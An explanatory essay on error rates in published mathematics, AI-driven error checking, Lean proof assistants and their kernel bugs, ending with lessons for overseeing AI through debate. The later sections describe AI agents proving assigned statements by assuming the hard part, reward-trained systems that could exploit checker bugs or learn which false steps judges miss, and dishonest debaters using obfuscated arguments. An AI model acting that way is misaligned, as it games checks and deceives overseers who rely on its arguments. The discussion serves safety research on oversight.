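The best-known estimate of how often errors occur is that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, a journal that summarises published papers, said this to the mathematician Philip Davis, who repeated it in 1972 and said that the remark was made "somewhat in jest". In 1935 Maurice Lecat had published a book listing about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. Greiffenhagen mentions both the remark and the book. Lecat's list can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct papers to compare it with.

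Published corrections and retractions are easier to count, but they mostly reflect which errors authors and journals choose to announce. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts know of many mistakes nobody has written down. A field could have few retractions because its papers are sound or because its members pass on corrections in conversation. Early counts are even less useful. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the 722 AI-written papers OpenAI released in October 2026 had been retracted by mid-November, but readers had had only a few weeks to look for errors.

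Formalization finds more errors because someone has to justify every inference. In *A corrected quantitative version of the Morse lemma*, Gouëzel and Shchur (2019) repaired a gap in the main proof of an earlier article by Shchur. The theorem bounds how far a reasonably efficient path can stray from the shortest one in a large class of curved spaces. The theorem was true despite the gap, and they verified the new proof by computer.

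Axiom's translation of the classification produced a much longer list, with 96 errors in 47 papers by one count. Neither project was designed to estimate an error rate. People formalize results they consider important and translate only the parts they need. If they replace a printed argument with an easier one, they may never discover whether the original was sound.

### A few dozen papers checked with AI

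Over several months in 2026, Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to look for mistakes in a few dozen published papers. It reported a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real.

One mistake was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and a former PhD student, Ramón Ruiz-Medina. According to the AI's output, the proof of Theorem 17 described certain functions incorrectly, but the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. Ruiz-Medina had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some other mistakes were worse, because the AI had found counterexamples to theorems as stated.

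If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 48, five papers are between 10 and 21 per cent. That is high for refereed work, but it is weak evidence about mathematics as a whole, because Castillo-Ramirez chose papers in areas of personal interest and had doubted the calculation in the 2023 paper for some time. Castillo-Ramirez also acknowledges that the experiment was small and that nobody knows how many errors the AI missed, so the true share in this sample may be higher.

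The method's main attraction is that a mathematician can quickly check a specific objection from the AI. Confirming that a lemma fails for n = 2, given the AI's explanation, can take a few minutes, while certifying the entire paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals run such a check on each submission and ask referees to examine the objections. This would help catch errors in the plausible steps that referees skip. However, a busy referee could read even less of a paper if the AI finds no errors in it.

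### Formal Papers

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a far larger collection of machine checks. Its Gemini 4 model had translated papers in mathematics and computer science into Lean and flagged some papers' main claims as false.

*DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*, by Noles, gives a total of 27,939 papers, of which 1,109 (4.0 per cent) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1 per cent for mathematics and 5.9 per cent for computer science. The total comes from an outside group's survey on 5 December, and other counts differ. *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, a Czech news report by miho, gives a total of 25,031, also with about 4 per cent marked as refuted. About another 75 per cent have notes about differences in wording and other minor reservations.

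The project's own website warns against reading the marks as an error rate, which here would be 4 per cent. According to the notice on Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, Lean's kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers and whether the remarks about them are right. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026), citing the project's documentation, adds that a discrepancy may come from an unstated assumption, a mathematical convention or a mistake in translation.

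A valid disproof can miss a paper's actual claim if the AI mistranslates it. Suppose a paper correctly states that (a − b) + b always equals a. If the AI writes this in Lean for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction follows a different rule, because these numbers include no negatives. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so (3 − 5) + 5 equals 5 instead of 3. Lean will then accept a proof that the translated statement is false, although the author made no mistake.

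Unstated assumptions are harder to classify. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper on Bayesian learning whose proofs assume that a quantity called the loss reaches its lowest possible value. But a quantity can approach a limit without reaching it, as 1/x approaches 0 when x grows. Google's AI gave a counterexample, added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. A strict reader could call the original theorems false as stated, while a specialist might say that everyone in the field takes the condition for granted.

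Other marks look more serious. miho describes a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Modern Dynamics* on ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. The paper claims that certain averages approach 1, but in the AI's example their real part stays at one half. The disputed claim is in the journal's version too. The AI repaired this part but raised further problems that it could not repair. A paper from the refereed conference ICALP 2026 adds a rule to a system of proof rules to make the system more powerful. According to the AI, the new rule already follows from the old ones, which would undermine three of the paper's claims.

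Specialists could probably settle each of these objections fairly quickly, as Castillo-Ramirez did with five, but nobody has yet done so for most of the collection. 新智元 reports that the records list entries as reviewed by AI agents, with the papers' authors not contacted. The collection also includes preprints that no journal had refereed, and the AI sometimes worked from an older version of a paper, so some of the real errors may not have got past any referee.

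A paper without a mark may also contain errors. The AI could assume a known result as an axiom if Lean's library lacked it, so some proofs depend on results that nobody has formalized. The AI can also produce a valid Lean proof from a faulty printed one by changing the argument without saying so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, stress that a successful Lean proof of the theorem does not show that the written proof was correct.

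These two kinds of uncertainty do not matter equally. Let r be the share of marks that are right, and s the share of unmarked papers whose main claim is false. Since 4 per cent of the papers have a mark, the share of all papers with a false main claim is

0.04 × r + 0.96 × s

If half the marks are right and 1 per cent of the unmarked papers are wrong, the total is about 3 per cent. If 10 per cent of the unmarked papers are wrong, it is nearly 12 per cent. Checking all 1,109 marks would determine r, but r can change the total by at most four percentage points. To estimate s, experts would have to check a sample of papers in which the AI found nothing, which is much slower.

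The difference between the two fields is also hard to interpret. Computer scientists may make more mistakes, or they may leave more conditions unstated, which would give the AI more chances to misread their papers.

### Why nobody knows the overall rate

None of these counts gives a useful error rate, because none uses a random sample of refereed papers. Lecat collected only errors. Formalization teams pick important theorems, Castillo-Ramirez picked papers of personal interest, and, according to Noles, 94 per cent of the papers in DeepMind's collection date from 2020 or later.

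It would also need an agreed definition of an error. Probably a very high share of papers have a misprint in a formula, and surely far fewer have a false main theorem, but many errors fall between these two. A missing condition, for example, might count as a slip or make the theorem false, depending on what readers in the field take for granted. Mathematicians disagreed about one short calculus argument, so they would be unlikely to agree on how many gaps there are in a thousand research papers.

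The largest obstacle is that the number of errors people find depends on how hard they look. The table at the start of this section would have been shorter if Axiom had not translated the classification, and any survey before October 2026 would have counted Walter's proof as correct. A low count in some area of mathematics may only mean that nobody has checked it closely, which is most likely in areas with few readers.

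## Why mathematicians turned to proof assistants, and what people must still check

Mathematicians began looking for better ways to check long proofs without a reliable estimate of how often such proofs contain errors. The older remedies are more referees, rewritten proofs, second proofs of the same theorem and stricter ways of writing. These all catch errors, but they depend on people reading individual steps, and people skip steps. Proof assistants check the steps by computer instead. People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem they meant, whether the code proves what the accompanying paper claims, and whether the checking software works.

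### Remedies without software

More referees can check more of a proof, but they may all skip the same familiar-looking steps. Even twelve referees could not finish checking the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

Rewriting a proof can close its gaps, but it often gives the next reader more to check. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. Quanta Magazine reports that the first version had problems. Helfgott believed he had fixed them, but the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal proof confirmed it in November 2026.

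A second proof by different methods is strong evidence for a theorem, because a single mistake cannot spoil two proofs that share no steps. For example, Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg gave an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, half a century after the first proofs. But a second proof doesn't show whether the first one is correct, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the first proof's methods. Few theorems with long proofs get a second one, because finding it can take as much work as new research.

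### Lamport's structured proofs

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who trained as a mathematician, tried to change how people write proofs. In *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that when he was proving facts about computer systems, the usual mixture of lemmas and prose left him lost in "a maze of details", unable to keep track of what he had proved. His remedy, borrowed from programming, was the structured proof, in which every claim has a number and its own proof. That proof either cites earlier claims or splits into a further numbered list, and the splitting continues until every line is obvious.

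This is decomposed checking by hand, with rules for the places where it tends to fail. Each list must end with the claim it is meant to prove, so the author has to write down why the parts are enough. In a proof by cases, the author must show in this last line that the cases cover every possibility. Each line may cite only claims that hold at that point in the proof, so an assumption made for one case cannot be used in another. Kempe would have had to cite the red–green barrier to justify his second colour swap, and might then have noticed that the first swap could break it.

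Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, demonstrates the method on a result from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. If the derivative f′ is positive throughout an interval, then f is increasing there. Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval and applies the mean value theorem, which supplies a point x between them with

f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a)

The left side is positive and so is b − a, which gives f(b) > f(a).

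Lamport imagines a curious child who asks "Why?" after every line. When the child asks why the mean value theorem applies, the answer is that f is continuous, a fact that Spivak proved 36 pages earlier and does not cite here. Lamport therefore expands this one line into three, where [a, b] means the numbers from a to b inclusive:

```
2.1  f is differentiable on [a, b].
       a and b lie in the interval, and f is differentiable there.
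2.2  f is continuous on [a, b].
       By 2.1 and Theorem 1 (differentiable functions are continuous).
2.3  Some x between a and b has f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a).
       By 2.1, 2.2 and the mean value theorem.
```

Writing a structured proof can expose errors if the writer is suspicious enough. Lamport used this method to find an error in a well-known topology textbook's proof of a standard theorem. A mathematician who tried to find the same error this way failed at first. After hours of work, he found it only when he typed up his proof for Lamport to read.

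People still have to read structured proofs. When Lamport and a coauthor submitted a paper with very detailed structured proofs, a referee called them tedious. None of the first reviewers had read the proofs, so the editor had to find another referee, who read them and found the structure very helpful. Lamport spoke about the method at a mathematician's 60th birthday celebration and again at the same man's 80th. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, he recalls that the second audience was calmer than the first but still not ready to try it.

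### The same three lines in a proof assistant

Line 2.3 still omits one condition of the mean value theorem, that a < b. If a and b are equal, the fraction is 0/0 and no number lies between them. Lamport points out in a footnote that Spivak's statement of the theorem leaves this condition out. The line is correct because Lamport had assumed a < b earlier in the proof, but he did not list the condition there, even though he was demonstrating how to leave nothing out.

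A proof assistant rejects any step that applies a lemma without proof that its conditions hold. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so Lean checks a proof much as a programming language checks that a function expecting a number isn't given text. The mean value theorem works like a function that takes proofs that a < b, that f is continuous and that f is differentiable, and returns a proof that a suitable point x exists. If one of these proofs is missing or concerns a different function, Lean rejects the step. In the Kepler proof, by contrast, later arguments applied the main estimate to regions that its printed statement did not cover.

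Users type an abbreviated proof, and a program called the elaborator expands it into a complete one, the proof term, which the kernel checks. Mistakes in the elaborator do no harm. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, calls it "untrusted by design" because the kernel has to reject a bad proof wherever it comes from. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which a verifier can check without trusting whoever produced it. This is why mathematicians can accept a formal proof from an AI system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

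Users also don't have to start from the axioms each time, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

For a long time, few mathematicians were willing to do the work of formalizing proofs. Lamport predicted in 2011 that mathematicians would not write completely formal proofs in the next 20 years, and Flyspeck took 20 work-years. AI has since made formalization much less work. Quanta Magazine reported that Meta's attempt to formalize 26 textbooks, published in May 2026, was full of errors. In September, Anthropic announced that its agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November its researchers had reduced this to 30 hours.

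### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, while formalization was still slow manual work, Scholze publicly asked for a machine check of one of his own theorems. He and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding parts of analysis so that algebraic methods would apply, and their theory depended on this theorem, a difficult result about what they call liquid vector spaces. Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof. He still had small doubts, and he suspected that nobody else had gone through the details.

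He called the challenge the Liquid Tensor Experiment. A team led by Johan Commelin completed it in Lean, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts. They verified the part that worried Scholze most within about six months and finished the whole theorem in July 2022. The proof was right, apart from the usual small slips.

Scholze's proof was a long, technical argument by a Fields medallist, the kind Voevodsky thought readers hardly ever check in detail. Scholze did not want people to rely on his reputation instead of checking the proof. Working with the team to check it also showed him what made the argument work.

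### Is it the right theorem?

The kernel checks a proof of whatever statement it receives. Buzzard, on his blog Xena, gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

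This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof, and people who keep failing to prove it will eventually wonder why. A statement that is too weak is worse, because it is easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of each for the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive, reaches a maximum. Without the requirement that the set is not empty, the statement is false, because an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum. The weak version replaces "some point x has a value at least as large as that of every y" with "for every y, some x has a value at least as large". This is trivially true, since x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof immediately, and someone who saw only the theorem's name would think it established something significant.

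A misleading definition can have the same effect. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library that defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime greater than 3. The library can correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who takes the name at face value will wrongly believe this of 2 and 3 too. The reader has to read the definition to see the restriction.

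Some theorems depend on many definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom's file stating the classification of finite simple groups draws on more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups.

Buzzard thinks the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's code states the classification correctly. It is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group. If the code defined the Monster wrongly and the real Monster dropped off the list, the theorem would be false and so have no proof. But the proof doesn't protect against a definition that lets in too much, because a longer list makes it easier to prove that every simple group is on it.

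Guu encountered a further problem when formalizing moonshine, a theorem that connects the Monster with a function from the theory of elliptic curves. The formal statement is only three lines long, but its symbols are defined across two large codebases, one of them Axiom's. The two used different versions of Lean and represented one of the central objects differently. Guu's team had to update one codebase, then construct a translation between the two versions of the object and prove that it preserved the algebra. Later updates could change the definitions again. The kernel can confirm that a revised library still compiles, but somebody has to judge whether the theorems still mean the same thing. Guu concludes that users will have to trust maintainers to do this, and that maintainers, rather than proofs, will be in short supply.

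*Paper2Lean* (2026) gives some idea of how often AI gets the translation wrong. Its system formalized 20 research papers on optimization, and experts who compared the results with the originals judged 473 of 494 items faithful. About 4 per cent were not judged faithful, even though all the projects were meant to end in working Lean code. Optimization is only one field, and a system that gets 96 per cent of items right can still misstate a theorem on which many others depend.

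### Does the code prove what the paper claims?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 open problems. Less than a day later it withdrew three of them because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Buzzard traces the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers came with Lean code.

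Buzzard counts 290 results that came with code. In about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has the impression that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this impressive too, but somebody who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would assume Lean had checked the conjecture.

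A Lean project can also compile when its central theorem depends, perhaps through many lemmas, on a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that separates two questions people tend to confuse: whether the Lean proof is complete, and whether its statement matches the one in the paper being formalized.

Even when both answers are yes, the printed proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a flawed proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem.

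Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. To bound a function, the paper uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean code uses five, so it proves a weaker bound by a somewhat different calculation. They do not claim that the paper's version is wrong, but anyone who wants to cite that version cannot rely on the Lean code.

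### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, so it has no bearing on whether the conjecture is true. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

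In outline, De Moura explains that when the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it built and checked a simplified copy that omitted parts of the original. The kernel never checked those parts, so they could contain a malformed expression. Ordinary Lean code cannot trigger the bug because the elaborator catches such expressions first. An attacker has to bypass the elaborator and send the definition directly to the kernel.

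One safeguard is to check the proof with a second, independently written kernel. The main one for Lean is Chris Bailey's nanoda, which is written in a different programming language. A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz file, but because of an unrelated bug that the current version had already fixed. The file hid an expression in the place Lean never inspected, and the old nanoda wrongly allowed that expression. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design.

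There were other bugs besides the Collatz one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes an earlier fix, from 22 July, for a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from September, lists three more ways to prove "False", which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found using the company's internal models. One required overflowing a counter on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Another also worked on nanoda, but lean4lean probably does not have that bug. The choice of second checker can therefore matter.

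All three September bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so someone honestly formalizing a theorem is very unlikely to trigger one. This is less reassuring when the author is an AI system trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted, since exploiting a bug in the checker is one way to get the reward. But the same AI systems are also good at finding bugs before anyone exploits them. Developers can fix a bug once and then recheck old proofs with little effort, whereas nobody can correct all human referees at once.

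Users also have to trust the logic that the kernel implements. Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate between ordinary set theory and the kind of type theory behind Lean, given additional axioms about very large infinite sets. Mathematicians who accept those axioms therefore have little reason to worry about Lean's logic in particular.

### The objection that proofs need readers

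In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to formal verification, mainly of computer programs, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it, generalising it and using it in their own work, and that a formal proof nobody reads goes through none of this. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renew the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*, in response to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call "industrial pollution" of mathematics.

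Part of DeMillo and Lipton's case concerns definitions. For many solids, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. This is Euler's formula, which Kempe used for maps. Mathematicians accepted a proof of it for solids before anyone had said exactly which solids it covered. The total is 0 for a solid picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside it. Mathematicians argued over such examples for about a century before they arrived at a good definition. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that software cannot settle whether a definition is the right one, and Guu's experience with moonshine supports them. But readers had also accepted a theorem that was false as they understood it. A proof assistant would at least have forced somebody to write down a definition of "solid" before proving anything about it.

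They also ask whether the proof checker itself can be trusted. Trusting Lean means trusting its kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system, and one false statement in a shared library could undermine every proof that depends on it. The bugs of 2026 make this a fair question, but DeMillo and Lipton overstate the evidence. They attribute nanoda's failure on the Collatz file to "shared architectural blind spots", while de Moura specifically describes two different bugs. The September proof that both Lean and nanoda wrongly accepted is a better example for their argument. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawals as a sign that automated checking is fragile, though the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code to check. Their prediction that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems was out of date when they published it, since Lean had already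 accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification.

Walter's false claim survived 40 years of social use, and it is the best reply to the idea that such use makes proofs reliable. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to pick one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor. This would be a good way to find out whether anybody understands the result, but it would not test a long proof well, because an audience cannot go through thousands of steps in one talk.

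Their strongest argument against correct but unreadable proofs is that Lean's output amounts to a single bit, verified or not verified, while a good proof gives its readers ideas they can use elsewhere. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but yield little insight. Some evidence suggests that AI-written proofs are clumsier than human ones. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40 per cent of the proofs would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 per cent in Mathlib. But people can edit a formal proof and recheck it after every change. Hales mentions an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions that shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Scholze also learned something about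 his own theorem from its formalization, though in that case the people writing the code were mathematicians who asked him questions.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman takes a position between the two sides. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers this basically an appeal to authority, and would claim to know them only after studying the proofs. Mathematicians also rely on authority for most of the published theorems they use. A proof assistant's reliability is at least easier to test than a busy referee's.

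The disagreement is largely about the purpose of proof. Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency and reliability of mathematics, and a sound formal proof serves that purpose even if nobody enjoys reading it. DeMillo and Lipton want mathematicians to understand more. They are right that publishing 722 papers does not in itself add to understanding, and that mathematicians have no duty to read them all. Mathematicians can therefore reasonably ignore an unreadable proof, but this does not give them grounds to doubt the theorem.

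### How much is left to judge

For three of the theorems in the earlier cases, it is possible to compare the length of the formal proof with what a person has to read to know which theorem it proves:

| Theorem | Length of the formal proof | What people must check |
|---|---|---|
| Four colours | 60,000 lines | About 200 lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | One line |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

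In each case the software has removed well over 99 per cent of the reading, including the work people do worst, which is staying alert through thousands of plausible steps. The amount people still have to judge does not depend on the length of the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a far longer formal proof than the four-colour theorem but a shorter statement.

The remaining work is checking the definitions. Their 5,600 lines would fill 140 pages at 40 lines to a page, and an average referee, at about 27 minutes a page, would take 63 hours to read them. The reader would need to know both Lean and the theory of finite groups, and would be looking for mistakes that are easy to miss, such as a condition that is slightly too weak. A mistake in a definition would matter more than one in a single step of a printed proof, because it would affect every theorem that uses the definition.

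Someone still has to read the definitions. When Buzzard wrote about the classification of finite simple groups in November 2026, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups.

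## What the record implies for overseeing AI through small human judgments

A kernel can check 43 million lines of Lean because every line is in a formal language. Much of the work people want from AI systems, such as advice on economic policy, has no formal version, so amplification and debate leave the small judgments to people. The argument from precedent is that the record of refereed proofs is a reason to trust those judgments. The cases support some of the argument's six steps much better than others.

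### Testing the argument from precedent

The argument starts from the premise that a long proof divides into steps that a competent reader can judge one at a time. This is roughly true, but a step can be much larger than it looks. Kapranov and Voevodsky's sentence beginning "Therefore" covered diagrams of every dimension, and nobody can judge the inference to Mochizuki's Corollary 3.12 without reading hundreds of pages of definitions.

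The second premise, that the theorem is true if every step is right, is a matter of logic, and proof assistants show how much can be verified by checking single steps. Lean's kernel checks one inference at a time, with no overview of the argument, and that was enough to verify the classification of finite simple groups. But a formal proof spells out every connection between its parts, and the kernel checks every line equally thoroughly. Human judges have neither advantage. Outside mathematics, most steps are also only probable, and small doubts about each one add up over a long argument.

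The third premise is that mathematicians have checked long proofs step by step for generations, and that the resulting literature is reliable enough to build on. The first claim is only partly true, since referees skip many steps and take others on trust. The second is truer of theorems than of their proofs. But step-by-step checking doesn't fully explain why the theorems are reliable, because mathematicians also tend to choose theorems they have good reasons to believe, and they often understand why a method should work before anyone has checked the details.

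For the same reason, the record does not show that people who can judge only small steps can together judge a huge argument. Nobody in the record was limited to judging small steps. Katz and Deligne were experts on the whole subject, and Simpson refuted a theorem without finding a bad step. A contractor who sees one question out of thousands has much less information than they did.

The fifth premise is that an AI system's work divides into pieces no harder to judge than the steps of a proof. Mathematics offers no evidence for this, but it is plausible for some work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one AI system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step and cites the documentation of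 a software library, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly look up which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code. A dispute about economic policy might instead depend on how households would react to a tax, which careful judges can disagree about.

Oversight through small judgments could still work, because its designers can try to avoid the ways in which refereeing went wrong.

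### How the same failures could recur

Each kind of failure in the proofs has a counterpart in a scheme that splits up an AI system's work:

| Failure | In a proof | In an oversight scheme | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge passes a false step | Walter's claim about a family of groups | A person approves a plausible claim about a function without trying the input on which it fails | Several judges, and a critic who earns a reward for a counterexample |
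| Sub-answers clash | Kempe's two colour swaps | One answer recommends deleting old files, and another relies on those files | A separate question about whether the answers work together |
| People assume that a branch is done | Mason's quasithin typescript | A plan is safe "if the security review passes", and nobody does the review | A list of every branch and who answered it |
| Someone reuses an old answer unchecked | The wrong number for M₂₂ | A system copies an answer from an earlier case with different conditions | A fresh check of the answer and its conditions |
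| Nobody can settle the final point | Corollary 3.12 | The debaters mean different things by "risk", and the judge cannot tell which meaning applies | Questions that force each debater to commit to one meaning |

The third kind of failure has already occurred in mathematics, where some of Axiom's AI agents proved their assigned statements by assuming the hard part.

In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano describe testing debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could make several claims that were each correct but misleading together, and the honest debater could challenge only one at a time. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round, asking which side's answer was better given all the claims made in that round. A similar question would have made Kempe's readers consider both swaps in his proof together.

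Dishonest debaters also made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no record of the later debate and so cannot adjust its answers to fit. This should expose a debater that changes position. It would help less in a dispute like the one over Corollary 3.12, where both sides have held consistent positions for years.

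### Where AI oversight differs from refereeing

Referees are usually unpaid, and nobody can make them read every line. People overseeing AI can assign every step to a judge, pay for the time it takes and ask several judges about the same step. They can also plant false steps and count how many the judges catch. This would let them estimate how many errors get through, which mathematicians can't do for their own literature.

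A scheme can also reward a critic for finding flaws, whereas a referee gains little by spending another month on a paper. AI critics can probably do this work. Axiom's agents found the exception to Walter's claim, and all five mistakes that AI reported to Castillo-Ramirez were real.

Most mathematicians want their proofs to be right, so their mistakes are accidents. An AI system trained with rewards for convincing a judge can learn which mistakes the judge misses, which makes it harder to oversee. Suppose a judge misses 10 of every 1,000 false steps, and all 10 come from a group of 20 that resemble well-known facts. If the mistakes are accidental, 1 per cent get through. A system that learns to make only mistakes from that group will get half of them past the same judge.

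Barnes and Christiano wrote that when nobody can check the right answer, training is likely to reward a system for saying what sounds plausible to the people in charge rather than what it believes. Such a system would have an incentive to make its arguments technical and familiar-looking, two of the conditions under which Voevodsky thought readers stop checking.

A false step is also more likely to matter in an AI system's argument than in a mathematical proof. Mathematicians usually had other reasons to believe their theorems, but the argument for an AI system's plan may be the only reason to favour it. If the argument fails, people may already have acted on the plan.

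### Obfuscated arguments

Rewarding a critic helps only if the critic can find the flaw. In their tests, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can say where. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

Prime numbers provide a simple example. If p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, while factoring such numbers can be practically impossible.

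Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. The smaller prime must be below the number's square root. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater knows from a primality test that one claim is false, but has to guess which one to challenge. If the guess is right, the dishonest debater splits that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. The honest debater has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the range that contains the factor six rounds in a row.

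The honest debater can also present a proof that the test works, but the dishonest debater can reply that this proof has a mistake somewhere too. The judge then has two long arguments to compare, and neither debater can point to an error in the other's.

According to *Debate update*, primes would probably not make debate fail, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics questions in their tests, on subjects such as icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, for each of these questions a debater could construct a dishonest argument that nobody could distinguish from an honest one.

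In this method, the debater starts with a wrong answer and looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater uses this claim to support the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

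Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In each of two examples that Barnes and Christiano give, less than half of the argument took about 30 claims to write out. To reach the right verdict, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered too much to ask.

More capable AI may not remove the difficulty. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation can be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. The debaters can then show the judge only a small part of those steps.

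Simpson was in much the same position as the honest debater when he refuted Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem without finding the false step. But Kapranov and Voevodsky had not designed their argument to hide anything. Mathematicians could also, in principle, find the error by following Simpson's sphere through the proof, while a search for the factors of a large enough number would never finish.

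Specialists could also accept Simpson's short argument without knowing what was wrong with the other one. A debate judge might be able to do the same when one argument is much easier to check. But Voevodsky, an expert who knew of both arguments, sided with the wrong one for fifteen years.

### Prover–estimator debate

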